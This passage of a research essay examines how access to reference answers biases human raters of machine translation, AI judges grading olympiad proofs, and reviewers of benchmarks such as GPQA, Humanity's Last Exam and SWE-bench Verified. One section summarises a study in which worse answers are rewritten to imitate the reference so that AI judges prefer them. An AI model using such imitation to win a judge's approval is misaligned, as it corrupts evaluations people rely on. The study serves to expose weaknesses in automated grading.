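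The argument holds by definition, but it doesn't show how often raters without the source go wrong in practice. In *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Picinini and Castilho (2025) asked four professional translators to rate translations from English into Brazilian Portuguese and mark the errors. The translators first saw only the Portuguese, with the whole document available, and a week later did the same task with the English beside it. The researchers tested one system's output alone and then compared two systems on other texts.

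| Output | Average rating out of 5, without and with source | Errors marked, without and with source | Major errors marked, without and with source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system by itself | 3.7, 3.8 | 24, 29 | 11, 9 |
| Weaker system in the comparison | 3.8, 3.8 | 43, 43 | 27, 24 |
| Stronger system in the comparison | 4.7, 4.6 | 15, 13 | 5, 4 |

The translators marked slightly fewer major errors in every case when they could see the source. Silent repair would produce this pattern, because awkward wording seems less serious to someone who can see what it should say. But the differences are small, and on the single system one translator's count of major errors fell from 26 to 15 while another's rose from 2 to 9. All four also did the task without the source first, so they could carry over errors they had already noticed.

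Picinini and Castilho also sorted the errors by whether a reader could detect them from the Portuguese alone, and judged 325 of 333 detectable. Some clearly are, such as one system's use of three different Portuguese words for the Great Wall of China, including the one for the wall of a room. But whoever sorts errors this way already knows what each one is, as with the second look at old chest X-rays, so the figure may overstate what a reader without the source would notice.

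Subject knowledge can partly make up for not seeing the source text. Picinini and Castilho cite a 2014 study by Schwartz in which a subject expert corrected machine translations without seeing the original. The expert felt able to correct 87% of the sentences, and 96% of those corrections were judged appropriate when later checked against the source, so the expert recovered the right meaning for about five sentences in six. This skill is valuable in an editor, whose corrections everyone can see, but it is a hazard in a rater, who may recover the meaning so easily that they don't notice how much they had to work out for themselves.

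### The dispute over reference translations

Fomicheva and Specia found that annotators with the same reference agreed slightly more, and that the groups' average scores differed. They took both findings as signs of a strong bias towards translations that resemble the reference. Ma and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that errors in how the first study estimated its margins of uncertainty had made them too narrow. For example, it had used only 50 random samples, where 1,000 is more typical. After correction, the margins for pairs with the same reference overlapped with those for pairs with different references. The gap of 0.76 points between the groups' average scores was also weak evidence, because individual averages differed by as much as 0.97 points among five people who all had the same reference.

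Ma and colleagues then ran a test on the original 100 translations from Chinese and another 70 from English into Spanish. Professional translators corrected each machine translation while looking only at the source. Crowd workers then scored every uncorrected translation in two separate rounds, once against an ordinary reference and once against its corrected version. The corrected version keeps all the sound wording of the machine translation, so raters have no reason to penalise the translation for being worded differently. If ordinary references caused such penalties, some translations would score well against the corrected version and badly against the reference.

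This hardly ever happened. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.885 for Chinese to English and 0.854 for English to Spanish, where 1 would be a perfect match. BLEU, an automatic measure that counts the word sequences a translation shares with the reference, correlated at only 0.399 and 0.588 with the same human scores. Each language pair had one clear exception. The Chinese one was caused by a mistake in the reference. In the Spanish one, the system and the professional chose different but valid meanings for "a straightforward man", with one calling him simple and the other sincere.

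Later papers disagree about what this study found. Gain and colleagues correctly report that it found no significant evidence of bias. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) cites it as support for the 2016 result and says that annotators with poor references were more biased and agreed less. The study did not compare good references with poor ones, and its conclusion was the opposite of what *REBEAL* reports.

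The result is good evidence against a large penalty for unfamiliar wording, at least when many carefully screened raters score each sentence. But we can learn little from it about silent repair, because every rater saw a correct version of the sentence. If a machine translation is too garbled for an ordinary reader to follow, a rater with the reference and a rater with the corrected version both still know what it was supposed to mean. They could both score it too generously and still agree with each other.

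### When a reference does mislead

A reference translation can still skew the results of a competition. In 2019 the annual machine translation contest WMT reported that a system from Facebook had matched human quality in translating German into English. Raters had compared the system's output and a human translation with a second human translation, the reference. The reference happened to be worded much more like the system's output than like the other human translation.

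In *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, Toral (2020) had three people compare the translations again, this time against the German source. The two professional translators among them preferred the competing human translation to the system's in 325 of the 544 cases where they had a preference. They also preferred it to the translation that had served as the reference. Toral concludes that reference bias probably contributed to the claim of parity. However, the new test also used professional translators instead of crowd workers and researchers, and gave them more of the surrounding text, so the reference may not explain the whole difference. The third person, who knew German well but was not a translator, strongly preferred the system's version despite seeing the source.

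References have become a weaker standard as the systems have improved. WMT raters also mark errors in the human references, as they do in system outputs. Kim and colleagues analysed the results for 2022 to 2024 and found that 19% to 87% of reference segments contained at least one error, depending on the language pair. The human reference ranked first in five of the six language pairs they examined from 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three from 2024. Kim and colleagues also put wrong names into references, and none of the automatic measures they tested reliably detected the change. A person who has only the reference and doesn't know the subject could not detect it either.

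Automatic measures also show more clearly than human ratings how much wording can matter. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, asked linguists to paraphrase reference translations as heavily as possible. People rated the paraphrases as slightly less accurate than the originals, at 81.8 against 85.3 out of 100. But using the paraphrases brought BLEU's ranking of 22 systems closer to the human ranking, raising the rank correlation from 0.72 to 0.79. The original references had favoured systems that copied the sentence structure of the source, as human translators often do.

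Adding the source does not necessarily solve the problem. COMET, a trained measure, scores a translation using both the source and the reference. Gain and colleagues gave it good translations and replaced either the source or the reference with an unrelated sentence. For German to English, the average score fell from 0.89 to 0.85 with the wrong source, but to 0.43 with the wrong reference. People may rely less heavily on the reference than COMET does, but researchers who show them both texts need to check which one people use.

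### Separating repair from penalties for wording

Silent repair raises the scores of flawed outputs, and penalizing unexpected wording lowers the scores of sound ones. These effects can offset each other, so a comparison of average scores can miss both. Separating them requires informed and uninformed raters to score two versions of the same output, one sound and one with a known flaw.

| Raters | Sound version | Flawed version | Penalty for the flaw |
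|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Informed, with a reference | 4.2 | 3.2 | 1.0 |

The informed raters' overall average is 3.7 and the uninformed raters' is 3.5, so the reference seems to have made little difference. In fact it has had two effects. Informed raters give the sound version 0.3 points less, perhaps because its wording differs from the reference. They also take off only half as much for the flaw. The repair rate is the share of the penalty that disappears when the rater knows the answer:

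$$\text{repair rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{penalty from informed raters}}{\text{penalty from uninformed raters}} = 1 - \frac{1.0}{2.0} = 50\%$$

The measure works only for flaws that an uninformed rater can see, such as a missing word or an unclear pronoun. If a fluent translation gives the wrong date, a rater without the source or a reference will deduct nothing, so knowledge cannot make the deduction smaller. An informed rater may deduct two points for the same mistake. A test that mixed wrong dates with unclear pronouns could find no average difference between the two groups of raters, even if each group had missed half of the flaws.

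None of the translation studies described here collected all four kinds of score. Picinini and Castilho came closest. They had the same people rate the same sentences with and without the source, but they had no correct version of each sentence to compare with the flawed one.

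## AI judges that are given the reference answer

People cannot unlearn a reference answer, so researchers who study human raters must either compare different people or risk the first rating affecting the second. An AI judge can rate the same output twice, once with the reference and once without, and the first rating does not affect the second. Several teams have done this, mostly with mathematical proofs. In some of their experiments the reference made lenient judges stricter, but in one it made strict judges lenient.

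### How a reference enters the verdict

An AI judge works from a prompt that a program assembles from a template. The prompt contains the grading instructions, the question, the candidate answer and, for some judges, a reference answer or marking scheme. The model writes its reasoning and a verdict in a fixed format, and the program extracts the score. No step forces the model to compare the candidate answer with the reference line by line. The reference can affect everything the model writes, including its account of what the candidate answer contains.

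If the question has a short factual answer, the judge mostly has to decide whether the AI's answer means the same thing as the reference answer. Proofs are harder to judge because a reference solution shows only one of many possible proofs. A marking scheme therefore assigns points to each part of the solution. One problem in the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) concerns the digits of large powers. Its scheme awards 1 point for a formula for each digit, 3 for rewriting the formula in a form that is easy to bound, 2 for the bound itself, and 1 for finishing the argument, which includes proving how many digits there can be.

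Templates also differ in their instructions for using this material. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reproduces three. In one, the judge must assume that the reference is correct. Another includes a warning that the reference may not be the only valid solution. In the third, the judge gives points and a reason for each item in the marking scheme. The grade is the sum of those points, so the judge never has to decide how good the proof is as a whole.

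### Gains from guidelines and references

A judge that cannot solve a problem has little to go on except how convincing the answer looks. Zhou and colleagues argue that privileged information fixes this. Their best-known result comes from RewardBench, a test with 2,985 prompts in which the judge sees two responses to each prompt and has to pick the one that people preferred. Privileged information raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro from 88.1% to 94.4%, close to the best models trained specially for such judgements. On the harder chat prompts, accuracy rose from 80.6% to 89.7%.

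These gains came from rating guidelines, not reference answers. For the ordinary chat prompts and the safety prompts, Gemini Pro wrote the guidelines after reading 20 rated responses from each subset. The researchers wrote one more by hand for the hard chat and reasoning prompts. Guidelines made from rated responses show a judge what this benchmark's labellers tend to prefer. The result is good evidence that knowing the task's intent helps, but it provides little evidence about the effect of knowing the answer.

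Vibe-Eval, a set of 269 questions about images, is a better test of reference answers because human experts wrote one for each question. On this set, privileged information more than doubled the judges' correlation with the average vote of five people. The reference answer helped most, adding more than 0.20 to the correlation. A description of the image added at most 0.07 when there was no reference. The paper also mentions guidelines that an AI model wrote by summarising people's ratings of each prompt, which could reveal some of the votes the judges had to match. The reference answers came with the dataset, so they do not have this problem.

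Gemini Pro relied less on appearances when it had the extra information. The share of its mistakes that a simple preference for longer answers would have produced fell from 73.3% to 63.6%, and the share that a preference for formatted text would have produced fell from 20.0% to 9.1%. But its preference for its own answers did not shrink.

### Proofs that look better than they are

An AI-written proof can be fluent, well organised and wrong, which makes it hard to judge without the solution. For *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) collected 435 AI-written solutions to 145 competition problems, which experts graded from 0 to 7. Six AI judges then graded the same solutions with a reference solution, a marking scheme, both or neither. The table shows how far each judge's average grade was above or below the experts'.

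| Judge | Neither | Reference only | Marking scheme only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +0.92 | +0.48 | −0.38 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5 | +1.03 | +0.80 | −0.18 | +0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.50 | +1.29 | +0.15 | +0.63 |
| o4-mini | +1.57 | +0.95 | +0.31 | +0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +2.58 | +2.45 | +0.42 | +0.73 |
| GPT-4o | +2.61 | +1.89 | +1.00 | +1.82 |

All six judges graded too generously without a reference solution or marking scheme. Adding the reference made them all stricter, and adding the marking scheme had a larger effect. But when the judges already had the marking scheme, adding the reference raised their grades by between 0.3 and 0.8 points. It also increased the average error for five of the six.

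Silent repair could explain this rise. A reference solution shows how to carry out the steps that a marking scheme only names, so it could supply whatever a sketchy proof leaves out. The experiment did not test this explanation. A more favourable one is that the reference may have helped o3 recognise steps that deserved credit, since o3 graded too harshly with only the marking scheme. With both, its average grade was almost exactly the same as the experts'.

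The reference and marking scheme protected o3 against both false acceptance and false rejection. Without them, it overscored weak proofs (graded 0 to 2 by the experts) by an average of 1.7 points. It scored strong proofs (graded 5 to 7) 0.8 points higher with them than without them.

One of the weak proofs was for a problem from the Putnam, a competition for North American university students. The informed judge found that a key inequality failed for some values and gave the proof 1 point. The uninformed judge called it "essentially correct" and gave it 7. Ma and colleagues inspected the 20 largest disagreements of this kind and found that 80% involved polished proofs with fundamental errors. The uninformed judge was most lenient on problems that o3 could not solve.

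These comparisons depend on the experts' grades, but the experts also saw the reference solution and marking scheme, so they may have filled in the same gaps as the judges. The judges also used the same AI-written marking schemes as the experts. When o3 received a new scheme, written by the same model from the same instructions, its average error rose from 0.96 to 1.16 points. Some of the apparent gain in accuracy therefore came from sharing the experts' scheme.

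Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *RefGrader*, also found that a reference alone helped less than a reference with a marking scheme. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to grade solutions from two collections of olympiad problems. Unaided, the model almost never gave a solution less than 3 out of 7. The researchers then gathered correct solutions from an online forum and had the model pick the ones closest to the solution it was grading as a reference. Finally, they had the model turn the reference into a marking scheme before grading.

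| What the judge had | Average error, contest problems | Average error, shortlisted problems |
|---|---|---|
| Problem and solution only | 2.32 | 1.76 |
| Similar reference solution | 2.27 | 1.58 |
| Reference and a marking scheme based on it | 1.49 | 1.26 |

Choosing a similar reference matters because a judge given one solution may still be unable to assess how much progress an attempt that takes a different approach has made. Extra computation does not seem to explain the improvement, since Mahdavi and colleagues did not get consistently better results when they averaged several grades from the unaided judge.

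### Proofs with planted errors

The experiment that found the opposite effect used a different kind of proof, which Ospanov and colleagues made by planting errors in correct solutions to the six 2025 USAMO problems. The errors ranged from small calculation slips to misapplied theorems and missing steps, and each was meant to lower the grade by a certain number of points. The final set had 48 solutions, including a few with no planted error. Two experts graded them independently using the reference and marking scheme. Their grades were within one point of each other on 85% of the solutions, and they then agreed on a single grade for each.

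The AI judges graded the solutions in two settings. In the Full setting they had the reference solution and marking scheme, and in the Blind setting they had only the problem and the solution to grade. Each judge graded every solution up to 16 times.

The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, with larger penalties for larger disagreements. The two experts' agreement with each other was 0.76. The researchers took each judge's most frequent grade as its verdict. Full information raised the judges' agreement with the experts by an average of 0.06, but no judge reached 0.70 with it. The best judge in the Blind setting reached 0.53.

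The paper's appendix gives each judge's average grade relative to the experts'.

| Judge | Blind | Full |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, without reasoning | −2.83 | +2.07 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, without reasoning | −2.51 | +2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with reasoning | −1.41 | −0.62 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −1.00 | +1.94 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | −0.87 | +0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, two versions | −0.61 and −0.42 | +1.18 and +1.35 |
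| GPT-5 | −0.60 | +0.96 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.15 | +1.90 |
| GPT-5 mini | −0.14 | +1.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.03 | +0.46 |
| GPT-4o | +0.80 | +3.06 |
| Qwen3-8B | +1.04 | +2.91 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +1.57 | +1.37 |

Thirteen of the fourteen judges gave higher grades with full information. Three were too generous in the Blind setting, compared with thirteen in the Full setting. On average, the judges' grades went from about half a point too low to about one and a half points too high. In a second set of proofs, where an AI model had planted the errors, seven of eight judges also graded higher with full information.

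A judge can become too generous and still agree more with experts overall. GPT-5's agreement with experts rose from 0.44 to 0.56 while its average grade went from too low to too high, because it got better at telling stronger solutions from weaker ones. Agreement fell for GPT-5 mini, Kimi K2.5 and the two Qwen models.

The experiment cannot show which part of the extra information was responsible. The Full setting added a reference and a marking scheme together, and it also had the judge award points for each item separately, whereas the judge in the Blind setting gave one overall grade. In the study by Ma and colleagues, a marking scheme on its own made judges stricter, so the scheme's contents alone are unlikely to explain the result.

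### Credit for steps that depend on an error

One USAMO problem is to prove that people can share a circle of cupcakes so that everyone receives a share they value highly enough. The correct solution pairs people with runs of neighbouring cupcakes. One of the flawed solutions pairs each person with a single cupcake instead. The rest of its argument uses Hall's theorem, which gives the condition for matching everyone in one group with a different partner from another, but the theorem can't make the proof work if the pairs are wrong. The experts gave this solution a score of 0.

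In the Blind setting, GPT-5 mini called the definition a fatal flaw and gave the proof an average of 0.75 over 16 attempts. In the Full setting, its average grade was 5.62. It found the same flaw and gave no points for defining the pairs, but it gave partial credit for applying Hall's theorem and for a later step, even though it wrote that both relied on the mistaken definition.

The judge noticed the error and described it, so this is not silent repair. Ospanov and colleagues blame the item-by-item grading, which doesn't assess whether the proof still works as a whole. Part of the gap may also be a disagreement about the rules. The researchers deliberately took points off later steps when a basic step was wrong, and a judge cannot be expected to follow such a rule unless the marking scheme states it. The project that supplied the schemes added overarching deductions of this kind to its 2026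 version.

One of the paper's examples suggests that larger models also have this problem, although the paper argues that they do not. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the strongest models in the study, graded a flawed solution to the cupcake problem with full information. It took off points for the wrong definition but gave full credit for the two later steps. Its average score was 5.25, while the experts gave the solution 0.

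Another case looks more like silent repair. One step in a proof about roads between cities relies on certain distances shrinking by at least a fixed amount each time. In the Blind setting, GPT-5 mini flagged that the solution stated this inequality without deriving it, and its average score for the proof was 2.94 out of 7. In the Full setting, it called the step "clear and valid" and gave the proof 7 in all 16 attempts. The experts gave the proof 1. If the judge would have given a sound proof 7 in both settings, the penalty fell from about 4 points to 0, a repair rate of 100%.

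Judges also sometimes notice an error but excuse it. Gemini 3 Pro found that an index in another proof was off by one, called it a typo and gave the proof full marks. The experts treated the error as a real gap and gave the proof a 5.

The researchers chose the GPT-5 mini cases because the grades differed so much between the two settings, so the cases do not show how common such cases are. A judge's written explanation is also not a reliable record of how it arrived at a grade. But average grades rose for almost every judge, so the problem is not confined to a few odd proofs.

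### Answers that imitate the reference

In *Curse of Knowledge*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a reference answer makes AI judges easier to fool. They took 1,056 pairs of responses, each with a better and a worse one, and generated a reference answer for each pair. An AI model then rewrote the worse response to share features with the reference, and was told not to change its meaning. If the meaning stayed the same, a good judge would still prefer the better one.

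On the original pairs, the reference raised the accuracy of all six judges, by 0.6 to 4.7 percentage points. DeepSeek-V3 gained the most, from 69.2% to 74.0%. But on the rewritten pairs, where the worse answers imitated the reference, the same judge was 1.7 points less accurate with the reference than without it.

Further tests used harder tasks, including olympiad mathematics with official solutions as references. Attacks that copied the reference's style worked especially well in mathematics, where Li and colleagues suspect that judges take stock phrases such as "therefore" as signs of quality. The paper also describes "solution fixation", in which a judge penalises valid solutions that use a different method from the reference. Attacks that exploited this tendency succeeded more than 45% of the time against QwQ-32B, a reasoning model.

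However, an attack counted as successful if the judge missed an error it had found before or gave the altered response a much higher score. The figure therefore measures only how often a judge accepts a flawed answer because it resembles the reference. Solution fixation also includes rejecting a sound answer because it looks different, which the figure does not measure.

Some flawed answers resemble the judge's reference even though the model that wrote them never saw it. For example, a model that remembers the outline of a well-known proof may reproduce its structure and vocabulary without the steps that make the proof valid. The proofs with planted errors are an extreme case, since most of their text comes from the reference.

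### Judges that already know the answer

An AI judge may have learned the answer in training, so removing the reference from the prompt does not guarantee that it grades without the answer. When the prompt does include a reference, the judge may rely more on the answer it learned.

*Judging Against the Reference* measured this by replacing correct references with wrong ones. For example, the researchers could replace the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon with another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann, or with someone unconnected with football. They told thirteen AI judges to mark candidate answers against whichever reference they received. A judge that follows these instructions should accept an answer that matches a false reference.

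Many AI judges did not follow the reference answer when it was replaced with a different one. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% with unrelated replacements and from 99.1% to 77.1% with plausible but wrong ones. The most common failure was to reject an answer that matched the reference the judge was given. Accuracy hardly changed when the replacement was the answer the judge itself would give, so the judges could do the task and failed only when the reference conflicted with their own answer.

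GPT-5 almost always followed the reference, and its accuracy never fell by more than 2.8 points. Reasoning before answering also helped. On a set of general questions, accuracy dropped by 28.9 points for one Qwen model but by 7.2 points for the version that reasons first. Model size alone did not help consistently, and neither did detailed instructions, worked examples or prompting a model to reason step by step. Jhang's tests of hindsight bias in AI models also showed that changing the prompt is not a reliable fix, since asking for several estimates does not reduce the bias uniformly.

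Whether ignoring the reference is a fault depends on the task. A judge that overrides a mistaken reference can reach the right verdict. But a judge that relies on its own knowledge cannot check answers against a deliberately unusual standard, and it is a poor stand-in for a reader who doesn't know the subject. For example, a model that already knows how to reset the router may understand "hold it until it flashes" without the manual.

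To test the curse of knowledge directly, researchers would ask an informed judge to predict how an answer would look to someone without the reference. The proof-grading experiments instead had judges assess whether a proof was correct and how much credit it deserved, and Ma and colleagues explicitly leave clarity and readability for later work. A judge can therefore do well in these tests but be bad at predicting whether a reader could follow the proof.

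### What makes a judge stricter or more lenient

References and marking schemes made judges stricter in one study of proofs and more lenient in another. The studies used different judges and prompts, which could explain the difference, but Ospanov and colleagues also had two Qwen models grade both kinds of proof. The table gives those models' average grades relative to the experts', before any extra training.

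| Judge and proofs | Without reference and scheme | With both |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, AI-written proofs | +1.98 | +1.11 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, AI-written proofs | +1.04 | +0.41 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, planted errors | +0.63 | +3.23 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, planted errors | −3.40 | +1.54 |

The same models became stricter on one set of proofs and more lenient on the other, so the proofs must account for much of the difference. The AI-written proofs were models' own attempts to solve the problems, and were often fluent but badly wrong. With a reference, an overly trusting judge could see that an essential step was missing or false. The proofs with planted errors matched the reference except where someone had inserted an error, so a judge comparing the two could easily miss the few lines that differed.

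The two sets also covered different problems and had different graders, so resemblance to the reference may not be the only cause. But that explanation fits the results for answers rewritten to imitate a reference, and the effect resembles the Moses illusion in people.

The effect of seeing the reference answer also depends on how lenient the judge already is. A judge that accepts almost anything well written can only become stricter when given the answer. One that penalizes every unexplained step has more room to become lenient, as the two DeepSeek models without reasoning did, raising their average grades by more than four points.

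Strict grading instructions can make an AI judge more or less accurate. When Ma and colleagues told judges that had both a reference answer and a marking scheme to follow the scheme to the letter, average grades fell by about 0.3 points for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and by nearly 0.4 for o4-mini. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini became more accurate, but o3, which had already been accurate, became too harsh.

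Ospanov and colleagues got a larger change by having the judge write the best case it could for giving the proof each possible grade from 0 to 7. The same model then rated how well these arguments held up against the proof, and a search procedure gave more of the ratings to the promising arguments. Gemini 3 Pro still had the reference and the marking scheme, but it went from grading an average of 1.38 points above the experts to 0.34 points above them. Taking the most common of 16 ordinary grades had not helped, because the model made the same mistake nearly every time.

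With the new procedure, Gemini 3 Pro gave the cupcake proof 0. The winning argument was that a valid theorem earns nothing when the definition it depends on is wrong. Qwen3.5-27B's grades went from 1.81 points too high to 0.98 points too low. Some of the extra strictness came from the procedure's rule of choosing the lower grade whenever two arguments tied.

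## Reviewers who see the answer while checking test questions

Real tests accidentally include wrong reference answers like those researchers deliberately gave AI judges, as well as questions with more than one reasonable answer. Reviewers are supposed to remove both before anyone uses the test, but they often check each question with its answer in front of them, which can make a bad question look sound.

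*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of AI reasoning in physics, describes a question that got through such a review. The question uses Basquin's law, which relates the stress on a material to the number of loading cycles it survives. The calculation needs a maximum number of cycles. The reference answer assumes 10 million, but 1 million is equally standard. Someone who tries the question unaided has to choose a figure and may notice that the question doesn't specify one, while someone who reads the solution first sees 10 million used without comment.

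*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) separates ambiguous questions like this one from questions with an incorrect answer key. Reviewers who see the answer can also miss a wrong key, because they can follow a plausible explanation instead of solving the problem themselves.

The reviewers of three well-known benchmarks, or standard tests for AI models, saw the answers at different points.

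| Benchmark | Contents | What reviewers saw |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry | The question alone, then the writer's answer and explanation |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 expert-level questions in many subjects | The question with its answer and explanation |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 programming problems from real projects | The accepted fix and its tests, then the problem description |

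### GPQA

Only GPQA (Rein et al., 2023) has a record of what its reviewers thought before they saw the answer. An expert answered each question, read the writer's answer and explanation, and then commented. The writer could revise the question before a second expert went through the same steps.

Across the full collection, the experts' own answers matched the writers' 65% of the time. The researchers then read the comments on the mismatches. In a quarter of these cases, the expert acknowledged or described their own mistake. Counting those cases as agreement raises the rate by about 9 percentage points (a quarter of 35), to 74%.

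Those 9 points may all come from real mistakes, since even experts slip on hard questions. But a confident explanation could also persuade an expert to abandon a defensible reading of an ambiguous question and call the original answer a mistake, and hindsight bias would make this more likely. The comments are not enough to fully separate the two explanations. However, persuasion can account for at most 9 of the 74 points, because the experts gave their first answers without the key.

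The remaining 26% are not all bad questions either. Experts in the same field know different things, and some probably made mistakes that they never recognised. Agreement is imperfect evidence too. An expert who guesses among four options will match the key a quarter of the time, and two experts can share a misconception.

The first expert to review one question about quantum computing approved it despite its flawed wording. The question referred to the Kraus operators of a quantum state, but these operators describe a process that changes a state. One formula was also wrong. The expert blamed their own carelessness for missing the answer, explained how to find it by elimination, and praised the question. A second expert pointed out the faulty wording, but it stayed because the writers revised their questions only once, after the first review. The first expert had also missed the fault before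 seeing the answer, so knowing the answer may not explain the oversight.

Developers mostly use a subset called GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions. A question qualified if both experts answered it correctly, or if one did and the other made a clear mistake. A comment written after seeing the answer could therefore help a question qualify.

For *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of correct and flawed solutions, new experts reviewed the Diamond questions. They disagreed with the question writers often enough that the researchers marked seven questions, or 3.5%, as unreliable. One of the original experts had already doubted several of these. The new experts worked from solutions based on the writers' explanations, which could have persuaded them too, so the true share of unreliable questions may be higher.

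### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected questions meant to be too hard for the best AI models of the time. Contributors had to show that leading models failed a question before it went to human review. Reviewers then checked that each question suited the subject, was hard enough, and had a precise, objectively correct answer. They did not have to fully check the contributor's explanation if doing so would take more than five minutes.

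Few people can solve an expert-level problem in five minutes. A reviewer who followed these rules could judge whether a question seemed to have one correct answer, but would often have to accept that answer without verifying it.

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, later checked the chemistry and biology questions. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that about 29% had answers that were wrong or misleading according to published research. Phan and colleagues responded with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions and found that experts disputed about 18%. The figure rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to count a question as disputed. FutureHouse's method was closer to this rule, so some of the gap between the two audits comes from how they counted.

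In another audit by the benchmark's makers, the rate of expert disagreement was 15.4%. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* gives a similar figure for physics, where 16 of 99 closely reviewed questions had an incorrect or physically impossible reference answer.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. They kept 668 unchanged, revised 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain. Some of the revised questions needed changes only to the explanation. When the answer itself was at fault, it was usually incorrect. Vague, incomplete or badly formatted answers made up less than a third of the answer defects in each of the five subjects they analysed.

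Some of these errors came with persuasive explanations. One question concerned speculative decoding, a way to speed up a language model by having a draft model propose the next piece of text and a target model accept or reject it. For a proposed piece *t*, the chance of acceptance is

$$r = \min\left(1, \frac{P_{\text{target}}(t)}{P_{\text{draft}}(t)}\right)$$

The question was what happens when the same model does both jobs. The two probabilities are then equal, so the answer is exactly 1. The original key gave a figure below 1, on the grounds that graphics chips can produce slightly different numbers in the two roles. The hardware explanation sounds like inside knowledge, so a reviewer could accept it without noticing that the question was about the algorithm.

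Nobody has tested whether reviewers would have caught more of these errors without the answers. The five-minute rule is a simpler explanation for many of them. The requirement that AI models fail each question also favoured questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers correctly will not match a wrong key. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong keys, and the models correctly answer 80% of the other 950. If the models match none of the wrong keys, 190 sound questions and all 50 bad ones go to review. Bad questions then make up 21% of those under review, up from 5% of those submitted.

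### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench tests whether AI models can fix problems in real software. A model receives the text of an issue, which is a bug report or request from the project's website, and the code from before the fix. It then writes a change to the code. The change counts as correct if it passes the tests that came with the developers' own fix and older tests for the rest of the software. The model never sees the tests.

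A test question is unfair if the issue leaves out something the tests require. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers checked 1,699 problems for the company. Three developers examined each problem, and OpenAI used the most severe of their ratings. It chose the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified from those that passed.

OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* told annotators to start by familiarising themselves with the pull request, which contains the developers' accepted fix and tests. They were then to read the issue, but not the discussion below it, and rate how well specified it was for an engineer who had only the issue text and the code. The instructions showed them the fix and tests again when they judged the tests.

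Fischhoff made a similar request when he told his students to answer as if they did not know how the war had ended. The rating scale left room for the same bias. A 0 meant the issue was clear, and a 1 meant it had blanks to fill in but could be sensibly interpreted. OpenAI rejected only problems rated 2 or higher, for which it was unclear what a successful solution would look like. The line between 1 and 2 depends on how easily a reader can fill in the blanks, and someone who has just studied the fix will find that easier.

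Even so, the annotators were not generally lenient. At least one of the three flagged 38.3% of the issues as underspecified and 61.1% of the problems for tests that might reject valid solutions. After further checks for other faults, OpenAI filtered out 68.3% of the problems.

One of the rejected problems concerned scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The person who filed the issue pointed out that the software ignored a setting called "copy" and asked whether this was intended. To pass the tests, a solution had to display a warning with the exact wording that the developers had agreed on elsewhere. The annotators needed to see the tests for this part of the job, because they could not have recognised the mismatch otherwise.

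### The 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified

*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a re-examination of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen from those that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they found. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 problems had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. In 35.5%, the tests required details of one particular solution, and in 18.8%, they checked for functions that the description never mentioned.

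OpenAI had picked problems that a strong model found difficult, so these percentages do not apply to the whole benchmark. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 flawed problems, which is at least 16% of the benchmark's 500. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated only 5% to 10%, partly because three annotators had checked every problem.

One of the flawed problems asks programmers to make a diagram tool show type hints, which are notes in code about what kind of data a variable holds. The tests import `get_annotation`, a function the developers created as part of their fix, but the issue never mentions that name. A programmer can solve the problem and still fail the tests if their code has no function with that name. An annotator who had just read the developers' fix might have thought of `get_annotation` as an ordinary part of the solution.

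That would be a clear case of the answer affecting how someone reads the question, but OpenAI doesn't say it happened. No group of annotators rated the issues before opening the fix, so there is nothing to compare the ratings with. The instructions also warned annotators about function names that appear in the tests but not in the issue. An annotator who missed this one may have been biased, hurried or unfamiliar with the code.

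The documents point to other causes. The developers wrote their tests to check their own fix, often without intending to use them on anyone else's. In a problem from the mathematics library SymPy, the developers had resolved three issues with one change and the tests covered all three, but the benchmark included the text of only one. The annotators were not necessarily experts in the software they reviewed, and anyone would find it hard to imagine every valid way to write a program. The rules also allowed tests that might miss some unusual but correct solutions.

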